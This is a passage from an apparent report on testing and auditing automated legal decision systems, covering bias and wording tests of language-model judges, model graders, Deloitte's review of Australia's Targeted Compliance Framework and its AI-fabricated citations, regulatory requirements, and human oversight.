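| System | Change the name | Change the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follows only the deadline instruction | Rejects both: pass | Rejects both: fail |
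| Follows the Act | Accepts both: pass | Rejects, then accepts: pass |
| Follows the Act but only for people named Smith | Accepts, then rejects: fail | Rejects, then accepts: pass |

An agency that ran only the name test would find no sign of bias in the system in the first row and would approve it. A program that rejected every appeal would also pass. Most bias tests are of this kind, so passing them is weak evidence that a system applies the law.

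Deciding which facts are irrelevant and which are decisive is a legal judgement. A tester who took the agency's instruction literally would count a hospital stay as a personal circumstance, expect it to make no difference, and fail a system that follows the Act. The agency can use this difference to find conflicts by having one person list the facts that the system must ignore, using only the agency's instructions, and another list the facts that must change the outcome, using only the Act. Any fact on both lists indicates a probable conflict.

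A third method is to give the same cases to two independently built systems and examine only the cases where they disagree. The agency doesn't have to work out expected answers for the cases where the systems agree, so it can test a very large sample. Ten thousand random appeals would include about 40 witness cases.

As with two encodings of a statute, the systems need to be built from different sources as well as by different programmers. If one team works from the agency's manual and the other only from the Act, their systems will give different answers about the appeal on day 41. With language models, some differences will be random, so the tester should rerun each disputed case before asking a lawyer to review it.

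### Changing irrelevant facts in 1,100 criminal cases

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) applied the irrelevant-fact test to sentencing. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and chose 65 attributes that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. Together the attributes had 161 possible values, and putting each value into each judgment produced 177,100 versions of the facts. For some attributes, the researchers left out crimes to which the attribute was legally relevant, such as bribery when they tested the defendant's occupation.

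They told 16 models to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and pass sentence on each version separately. They then measured three things:

- Inconsistency is the share of judgments in which the sentence changed when only the attribute changed, averaged over the attributes.
- Bias is a change that tends to go in one direction, such as longer sentences for poorer defendants.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from those of the real court for one group than for another.

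To measure bias, the researchers compared each judgment only with altered copies of itself, so differences between crimes could not distort the result. This gave 96 comparisons for each model. At a 5 percent significance threshold, about five of the 96 would look significant by chance, so they tested whether a model had more significant results than chance would explain.

Of the 15 models tested at minimum randomness, 14 showed significant bias overall, and 14 showed imbalanced inaccuracy. The paper gives two figures for average inconsistency, over 15 percent and around 18 percent. Where the effects were significant, the models were generally more lenient towards women and tended to be harsher towards defendants with rural household registration. Earlier research had found similar patterns among human judges.

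Some of the measured inconsistency may not come from the attributes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that models can answer identical input differently even at the least random setting, and they counted any change in the length of a sentence as an inconsistency. A tester can separate this randomness from the attributes' effect by also running the unchanged case several times.

The level of the court, one of the most influential attributes, is also arguable. Higher courts generally hear more serious cases, so a model might treat the court's level as a sign that the crime was worse than the summary suggests. This would still be wrong when the facts are identical, but it differs from prejudice against a group, and an agency would fix it differently.

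Unexpectedly, models with more inconsistent output showed fewer significant biases, and raising the randomness setting reduced the number of biases detected. Noise probably hid the biases, so an erratic system can pass a bias test more easily than a consistent one without being better for defendants.

The first two measures would also give a perfect score to a model that sentenced everyone to three years. The third measure partly covers this gap because it compares the models' sentences with the real ones. On average, the models were off by about 65 months. Hu and colleagues did not report testing whether changing a decisive fact, such as the amount stolen, changed the sentence as the law requires.

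Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not work through a problem before answering. Within this group, newer models were not significantly less biased than older ones. This is a reason not to assume an upgrade will fix the bias, but it doesn't show how the much larger models released since would perform.

### When the better advocate wins

A party's skill at arguing also should not decide a case, though the content of the argument may. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so the researchers had no agreed correct answer to use as the expected result.

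They measured a relation between results instead. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, some for each side of every case. Twenty set-ups of other or the same models acted as judges. Each judge received the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates, and named a winner. Every advocate argued for both sides across the trials, so if only the merits mattered, each should have won about half the time. For two advocates who won m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, the measure is:

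persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The score is 0 if two advocates win equally often, 0.25 if one wins 75 percent of the time and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the more successful advocate typically won 58 to 70 percent of the time. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of trials, depending on the judge.

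The researchers then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials where GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 argued against each other. They also ran the judges without any arguments to see how often each judge returned its usual answer.

| Judge | More successful advocate won | Result changed when order reversed | Gave usual answer without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 97% |
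| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 11% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 93% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat version | 69% | 16% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 72% |

GPT-5 nano has the best result in the first column only because it had trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones. Reversing the order changed its answer more than half the time. In another test, Suttle and Lillis showed it a single argument against its original decision, and it switched in 82 percent of trials. An agency that measured only persuadability between two advocates might have chosen this model, even though it was the worst judge of the five.

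Suttle and Lillis conclude that order affected almost all the judges much more than ordinary variation would explain. This seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which departed from its usual answer 3 percent of the time. At that rate, two runs would differ in at most about 6 percent of trials, but reversing the order changed the answer in 18 percent. The evidence is less clear for Gemini, which departed from its usual answer 8 percent of the time. Two runs could therefore differ in up to 15 percent of trials (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), and reversing the order changed the answer in 11 percent. Repeating the same trials in their original order would have given a better comparison.

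It is also unclear how low a judge's persuadability should be. A judge that no argument could persuade would deny the parties a real hearing. One advocate may win more often because it raises a legal point that the other missed, and a judge should respond to that. The researchers found some evidence that legal content mattered, since advocates did slightly better when they had a summary of the arguments from the real case.

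Most benefit appeals have no opposing advocate, so the test with a single argument may be more relevant to them. In Suttle and Lillis's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11 percent of trials when it was given only the facts and an argument against its earlier decision, and in 55 percent when the argument came as a reply to that decision in a continuing conversation. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often in the conversation, in 11 percent of trials rather than 17. A claimant who can reply to a draft decision might therefore do much better with one model than with another. An agency that plans to allow replies has to test the whole conversation, because tests of the first decision would not show this difference.

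### Different wordings and repeated runs

Rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting from the bench* with 138 insurance scenarios. In one, a policy covers damage to a car and its accessories, and a minor accident damages the GPS navigation system inside the car. The researchers asked in nine ways whether the policy covered each loss. One version swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and another asked whether the model agreed that the policyholder was *not* covered.

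Fifteen models gave 2,070 sets of answers to nine wordings of the same question, and only nine sets were unanimous. This partly reflects wordings that are hard for people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that the policyholder is not covered. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the scenarios. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases.

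When the researchers used the plainest wording, three of the models each gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios, so they would pass any test that checks whether changing a name or an address changes the answer.

The researchers chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would change its answer. However, the test is easy to repeat on a current model. An agency could ask both "Should this appeal be accepted?" and "Should this appeal be rejected?", and treat contradictory answers as a failure. The test matters even if the deployed system always uses one fixed wording, because an answer that depends on the phrasing probably doesn't rest on the law, and somebody may later edit the prompt.

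A language model can give different results for the same test case, so testers need to run each case repeatedly. A coded program gives the same result every time, so one run is enough. If a language model wrongly rejects an appeal in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90 percent chance of missing the error, and ten runs still have a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰). The tester needs 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong rejection.

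### Can a model mark the tests?

Hundreds of cases with dozens of runs each produce more text than lawyers can read, so developers often use another language model as a grader. The Polish exam is a useful check on this practice because human examiners and GPT-4o marked the same judgments. The examiners used their normal standards, and GPT-4o received the official marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

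| Author of the judgment | Examiners | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The judgments were marked out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. The examiners failed all three candidates, but GPT-4o passed them all comfortably and gave the best and worst judgments similar marks. The two sets of marks differed most on the use of legal provisions. The examiners gave all three judgments 0 out of 30, partly because the judgments relied on irrelevant or non-existent articles, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28.

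Results for three judgments and one grader from 2024 show that a grader can be unreliable even when it has the correct analysis, but they can't show how well a current model would mark. Before relying on a model to mark drafts, an agency could have lawyers mark a sample, including some drafts with deliberate legal errors, and check that the model's marks fall when the lawyers' do.

The exam also shows that testing a system in parts can make it look more competent than it is. GPT-4.1 was about 98 percent accurate at extracting facts such as filing dates and fees from the 101 past cases, and it answered 74 percent of the exam's multiple-choice questions correctly. But the judgment it wrote addressed a legal problem that was not in the case.

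A model that grades text can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models grade 320 texts written for personnel departments, such as performance reviews. Each model checked every text 90 times against questions like "Is the word count 200 or less?" The yes-or-no verdicts agreed more than 99 percent of the time, but the reasons often varied. For example, a model might report 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and answer "yes" both times. In one of the two tasks, the word count a model gave most often appeared in only 19 percent of its answers.

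The measure of reasons was strict. If a grader called a text "action-oriented" but quoted a different verb each time, its reasons counted as unstable, even though every quotation might have been fair. The inconsistent word counts are a clearer fault, because a text has only one correct count. Shergadwala did not measure whether the verdicts were right, so the 99 percent shows only that the graders repeated their verdicts. The study recommends using code for anything that code can check. For the late appeal, a short program could compare the system's outcome with the expected one, leaving only the letter's reasons to a grader.

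Shergadwala left out conditional instructions, of the form "if X, do Y". A grader who sees only a text without Y can't tell whether X was false or the system ignored the rule. The Act's illness exception has this form, so a grader who reads only a rejection letter that doesn't mention illness can't tell whether the claimant was ill. A built witness case solves this, because the tester put the hospital stay in the file and can tell the grader to look for it.

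### What a clean result means

When a coded program passes its test cases, the tester knows that this version will give the expected answers to those cases until someone changes the program or the data it uses. How far the result extends to other cases depends on the code. A program that only compares two dates will treat day 42 like day 41, and a programmer can confirm this by reading the code.

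For a language model, repeated tests of a case can put an upper limit on its failure rate. If n independent runs produce no failures, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. After 300 clean runs of the appeal on day 41, an agency could say that this version of the system probably mishandles that appeal less than 1 percent of the time. An appeal from a claimant who was ill at home would need its own tests.

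Testing a random sample of appeals supports a broader but weaker claim. If the system makes no errors on 748 randomly chosen appeals, its error rate across all appeals is probably below 0.4 percent, which could still mean up to 40 wrong decisions in 10,000. This estimate assumes that future appeals will resemble past ones. That assumption can fail in a bad flu season, for example, when many more people will miss the deadline because they are ill.

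The conclusion also holds only for the exact combination that the agency tested, including the model version, system prompt, search software and collection of legal texts. If the vendor replaces the model, the agency has to run the cases again. This takes little work if the agency has kept the witness cases, along with the expected answer and legal reason for each.

An agency can report which suspected conflicts it tested, which cases it used, and how the system resolved each one. Readers could then see that nobody had tested, for example, the case of a claimant who missed the deadline because her child was ill. The agency cannot conclude from any of these results that its instructions are free of conflicts.

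## What do legal audits add, and which checks are required?

A legal audit compares a system's instructions with the law that authorises them. Because it starts from the statute, it can reveal that a legal duty is missing from the system. Other checks may miss this, since test cases show what the system does and a solver finds contradictions among encoded rules.

### A traceability audit, step by step

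In a traceability audit, auditors build a table that links each legal duty to the text that carries it out, then look for gaps.

1. They list the legal duties in the statute and regulations, along with general ones such as giving reasons. For each, they note the section number, the date of its last amendment, and whether the official "must" or "may" act.
2. They link each duty to a business rule.
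3. They link each business rule to the lines of code, or the sentence in a prompt, that implement it.
4. They look for duties without code.
5. They work backwards from the code and prompt, looking for text without legal authority.
6. They look for provisions that the legislature has amended since the last software release.

For the late-appeal system, the row on illness might contain these entries:

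| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | Accept a late appeal if illness caused the delay |
| Authority | The Act's illness exception |
| Must or may | Must |
| Business rule | None |
| Prompt text | "Apply the Act" |
| Other text on the same decision | "Apply the 30-day deadline to everyone and give no weight to personal circumstances" |
| Authority for that text | The Act sets the deadline, but nothing in it supports "everyone" or the ban on personal circumstances |
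| Witness case | Appeal on day 41 from a claimant who was in hospital |
| Finding | Conflict: refer to the agency's lawyers |

The row shows the conflict only because it has a column for other text on the same decision. Without that column, "Apply the Act" would look like a valid link, and a hurried auditor might tick the row. The auditor also has to break the deadline instruction into parts, because the Act authorises only some of it.

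Working backwards produces many false alarms because code that loads a page or formats a date needs no legal authority. Programmers can prevent most of them by labelling technical code separately from code that implements a legal rule.

A link also records someone's judgment that two texts match, and that judgment can be wrong. Even correct links would probably not have exposed the Universal Credit problem. When a system uses a language model, a link to a prompt proves only that the prompt contains the instruction. Auditors also need a test result to know whether the model follows it, and they cannot link behavior the model learned in training to any sentence.

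### Deloitte's review of the Targeted Compliance Framework

The best-documented recent audit of this kind took place after deployment. DEWR, the Australian employment department, hired the consultancy Deloitte in December 2024 to compare the Targeted Compliance Framework's code with legislation and policy. By then, the system had been running for more than six years and had unlawfully cancelled hundreds of people's payments.

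Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) examined whether DEWR's policies, business rules and software applied the framework consistently with the law. Deloitte also looked for urgent risks, assessed DEWR's oversight of the system, and compared the framework with other large government programs. Its staff read the legislation and DEWR's guidelines, studied the code, and interviewed technical, policy and assurance staff. According to a February 2025 entry in DEWR's *TCF Assurance Review Progress Report*, they also mapped risks onto diagrams of the framework's processes and the related business rules.

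Deloitte found no documented links between the statute, DEWR's policies and the code. DEWR's business rules did not accurately represent the law, and they mixed legal rules with purely technical ones. Programmers had often bypassed the part of the system meant to hold its rules and written fixes directly into the code, which left thousands of lines that were duplicate, conflicting or needlessly complex. Without a map of the system, programmers had to work through several databases by hand to make any change. Deloitte accepted that these problems were partly explained by DEWR having no dedicated budget for maintaining the core system.

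Several provisions of the Act require an official to make a decision before a job seeker is penalised. Deloitte found no evidence that the software ever had a function for such decisions, or that anyone had switched one off.

DEWR had publicly reported three "IT defects", which affected 1,326 people. In two, the code worked as its designers had intended in 2018, but they had translated the policy badly. Programmers introduced the third in February 2024 while repairing one of the others. Deloitte said these findings made it more confident in the software's stability, which would have reassured a tester looking only for malfunctions, but less confident in the rules.

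Between July 2024 and March 2025, DEWR paused penalties under four provisions, one or two at a time. With a table of every provision that requires an official's decision, it might have identified all four at once. The pauses also did not fully work. According to Deloitte, the 45 later cancellations under section 42AM happened after DEWR had paused that provision. DEWR attributed these cancellations to errors in its internal processes.

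### Why Deloitte could not give assurance

Deloitte declined to give assurance on the system's decisions, on the policies and business rules, or on DEWR's oversight. The missing links were a major reason, because without them nobody could show that a given penalty met the tests in the Act. In the June 2025 version of the statement, Deloitte also said it had only a limited view of older code, lacked full documentation of how the system reached decisions, and could not check live data.

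Deloitte's engagement also excluded legal advice, and Deloitte described its work as advisory and "not an audit" under Australian auditing standards. It could report that the software did not provide for a decision that the Act requires, but not that any particular cancellation was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that question separately. An agency that commissions an audit before deployment would do better to include lawyers from the start. If the auditors cannot get the documentation they need, the agency has a good reason to delay the launch.

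The June version contained one reassuring figure, a detected error rate below 0.01 percent. Deloitte compared this with error rates of 5 to 6.5 percent for manual data processing and said the low rate did not justify suspending the whole framework. The figure seems to come from dividing the 1,326 affected people by the roughly 38 million cases processed over five years (640,000 a month), which gives 0.0035 percent. But this counts the same person as a new case every month. Dividing by 640,000 people instead gives about 0.2 percent.

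More importantly, the 1,326 people do not include the 964 whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled under section 42AF(2).

### Errors in the audit itself

On 22 August 2025, a journalist asked DEWR about the references in Deloitte's Final Report, dated 4 July, after a welfare academic had noticed errors. According to letters released by DEWR (2025) under freedom of information law, the report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The report cited one of them on five pages. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist, and the report gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. On 27 August, the journalist sent DEWR further questions about the report's citations of court cases.

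Deloitte explained the errors in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In DEWR's reply, a deputy secretary complained that Deloitte had not told the department that AI had caused the errors, and asked the firm to repay the final instalment of $97,587.11. Deloitte agreed to repay that part of the AU$440,000 contract, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

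Wrong references are a serious fault in an audit that is supposed to link code to law. The June statement cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Act as the framework's legal basis, while the September version cites sections 41AC to 42Z. Only the second range includes section 42AF, which governs the unlawful cancellations, so a reader who followed the original footnote would have looked in the wrong part of the Act.

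Deloitte sent corrected versions on 26 September 2025, and DEWR posted them on 3 October. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the Final Report, mentioned "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Region, a Canberra news site, reported that more than a dozen errors had been removed. Deloitte's covering letter also listed a corrected summary of the court case and a new note on the use of AI to analyse the code.

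Deloitte's chief executive accepted in the firm's *Apology* (2025), dated 14 October, that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". DEWR replaced the Final Report again on 3 February 2026. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026) attributes the replacement to "identified corrections" but doesn't list them.

Deloitte maintains that the errors do not affect its findings. That is plausible for the findings on code and business rules, which rely on DEWR's documents and staff. A DEWR briefing, apparently about an Ombudsman's report, also noted that the report shared themes with Deloitte's review, including traceability and discretion. But outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind these findings, because the statement cites documents and interviews only by codes such as "ED75" and "MR18". An agency could ask someone with access to the files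 to trace twenty randomly chosen findings to their sources, much as the academic who found the missing books did with the footnotes.

### What official texts require before use

Laws and official guidance on automated decisions mostly require general testing, risk assessment and human oversight. None of the six texts below expressly requires a search for conflicting instructions, although several of the checks could uncover such conflicts.

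The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk most AI systems that help judges apply the law to facts, or that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits. The category also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so it would probably include a tool like the AI Arbitrator if it were used in the EU. The developer must assess foreseeable risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and test the system against metrics chosen in advance. For these uses, the developer usually checks its own compliance. A public authority must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the system. Legislators postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

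Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before a system is used. They must test the data and the model for unintended bias and other factors that could make outcomes unfair. They must also consult their legal services from the concept stage. Higher-impact systems also need peer review. A department's lawyers could find conflicting instructions during this process, but the directive does not require them to compare each instruction with the others.

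A memorandum issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025 requires American federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment and prepare an impact assessment. High-impact AI includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal effects. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing. The memorandum does not bind courts or state governments, so it does not directly cover the state agencies that decide claims for unemployment benefits and food assistance.

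Australia's technical standard for AI in government is more detailed about testing. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* requires agencies to keep testers somewhat independent from developers and to define how to judge whether a test has passed. Where no full specification exists, agencies may use an earlier version of the system as a reference. This would be dangerous after a change in the law. If DEWR had compared each new release with the previous one, the unlawful cancellations would have counted as correct. Agencies "should" also trace test cases to requirements, but a business rule can count as a requirement even if the statute has since changed.

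The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27* requires a person to check the design of the tests, but not the instructions, for "correctness, consistency, and completeness". Agencies must also test whether the system logs warnings, errors and system changes. A system that resolves conflicts silently produces no warning or error for them, so it could pass this test without ever recording a conflict.

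The New South Wales Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* comes closest to describing the audit needed. It advises agencies to commission "a thorough legal audit" of how programmers turned the law into code, preferably from lawyers who did not help design the system. A lawyer who approved an interpretation during design is likely to read the code the same way again. The Ombudsman also advises testing before launch and regularly afterwards.

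In December 2025, UNESCO published guidelines for the use of AI in courts and tribunals. They set out general principles, such as auditability, transparency and human oversight, and let each court choose its tests.

| Text | Does it cover programs made only of hand-written rules? | Check most likely to find a conflict | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Generally no | Risk assessment | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for these uses |
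| Canadian directive | Yes | Advice from legal services | Yes, on federal departments |
| US memorandum | No | Testing before deployment | Yes, on federal agencies, with waivers |
| Australian technical standard | Written for AI systems | Human check of test design | Says "must", but the two statements give no penalty |
| NSW Ombudsman's guidance | Yes | Legal audit of the code | No |
| UNESCO guidelines | Written for AI systems | Audits, with no set method | No |

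The second column matters because the best-documented conflicts occurred in ordinary programs. The EU and US definitions of AI generally exclude software that only follows rules written by people, such as the Targeted Compliance Framework and the Universal Credit calculator. Administrative law still applies to these programs, but it usually takes effect through a complaint or court case after somebody has lost money.

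A short addition to any of these texts would close much of the gap. It would require the agency, before deployment, to list the instructions that bear on each decision, name any pairs that can conflict, and state how the system resolves those conflicts. To ease any burden on small projects, an agency could keep the list fairly short by including only decisions that refuse, reduce or cancel something.

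### Who may settle a conflict?

Who should resolve a conflict depends on where the two instructions come from. In the late appeal example, an agency's instruction contradicts a statute, so the agency cannot choose between them. Its lawyers can confirm that the statute prevails, and the agency can then correct the prompt.

Agency lawyers have less authority when a statute's provisions conflict or its wording supports two readings. They can adopt an interpretation so the system can operate, but a court may later reject it. Courts generally wait for a real dispute, so they can seldom settle the question before deployment. If the choice is about policy, such as whether roommates should receive the housing benefit for sharers or the one for single bedrooms, the legislature or a minister with power to make regulations should decide.

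Lawyers and programmers also cannot decide in advance how officials will use their discretion. The NSW Ombudsman tells agencies to assume they can never fully automate a discretionary decision under existing law. An agency that wants full automation should ask the legislature to amend the statute, and the Ombudsman suggests the amendment could also cover testing, auditing and accountability.

A vendor has no legal authority to settle any of these conflicts, but it often does so because its staff write the code or the prompt. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* reports on a workshop of American officials, technology companies and lawyers for people affected by automated decisions. The participants recommended that a system's automated features never displace the criteria in the law, and that contracts stop vendors from using trade secrecy to block challenges. These recommendations are not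 binding, but an agency can write them into its contracts. It could also require the vendor to report every conflict it finds and wait for instructions.

### Recording the decision and testing it again

Whoever settles a conflict should leave a record that a later programmer can find. For the late appeal, the traceability table could include:

- both instructions, word for word, with the date of each version
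- the witness case and its expected answer
- the name and legal power of the person who decided
- the reason, such as "the Act outranks an agency instruction"
- the code or prompt text that the agency changed as a result

The legal power matters because people can easily mistake an intention for authority. DEWR's staff relied on their belief that the 2022 amendment would not change existing practice. They would have struggled to complete a form that required them to name the provision that still allowed automatic cancellation.

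When the legislature amends a provision, the agency can search the table for every row that cites it. A lawyer should then work out a new expected answer before anyone reruns the witness case. An outdated expected answer can be worse than none, since a tester who still expected "cancel the payment" after Australia's 2022 amendment would have approved an unlawful program.

Deloitte recommended that policy, legal and technical staff all assess any change to the framework's software, and that DEWR keep copies of the current version in case an update went wrong. Restoring the previous version is sensible after a technical failure, but if the update implements a change in the law, it also brings back the old rule. The agency might then have to stop automated decisions of that type until programmers repair the update. It should test this stopping mechanism too, because 45 people lost their payments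 after DEWR's pause.

### Human review as a last check

Many agencies and courts rely on a person to catch whatever earlier checks missed. The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can reject the output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much.

The evidence on human review is mixed but not very encouraging. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He worried that having a reviewer could make a faulty system seem acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use the system.

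More recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73 percent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85 percent for those given only correct recommendations. All 44 had been trained in using AI and were free to ignore the advice. The comparison may exaggerate the harm from deference, because the second group had correct advice on every case. A third group without any advice would have separated the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice.

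*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments, one with civil servants, in which people were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. So officials may not be especially trusting of algorithms. But this does not show that they notice errors, since they may also defer to a mistaken colleague.

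Deloitte's faulty references are another example, though only one case. Its staff had been trained to check AI output against sources, and any of them could have searched for the books by title. Checking a legal draft for a silent resolution is harder because everything in the draft may be true. A rejection letter for the late appeal might correctly state that the deadline was 30 days and that the appeal arrived on day 41. An official who checked the letter against the agency's own instruction would approve it. To discover the problem, the official would have to open the file, find the hospital record and remember the Act's exception.

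Such cases are also rare. If 0.4 percent of appeals trigger the conflict, an official who reviews 20 drafts a day will see one about every twelve working days. By then she may have approved some 250 drafts in a row without finding anything wrong, and may understandably have started to read faster.

The NSW Ombudsman says that for human involvement to be more than a formality, the reviewer may need enough time, access to the source information, an understanding of how the system works, and the authority and practical ability to reject its output. An agency could meet all these conditions and still miss the late appeal if the reviewer does not know that the two instructions conflict. The system could help by showing which instructions it applied and which it set aside, if tests have shown that this account is reliable.

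Agencies can also measure how well review works. Before launch, they could mix witness cases with wrong drafts into a reviewer's normal work and count how many she catches. If she approves 12 of 20 wrong rejections, she has caught fewer than half. The Ombudsman also suggests regularly giving a random sample of cases to people who decide them without the system. These officials cannot defer to a draft they haven't seen, but they could still make the same mistake as the system if they follow the same faulty manual, so at least some of them should work directly from the Act.
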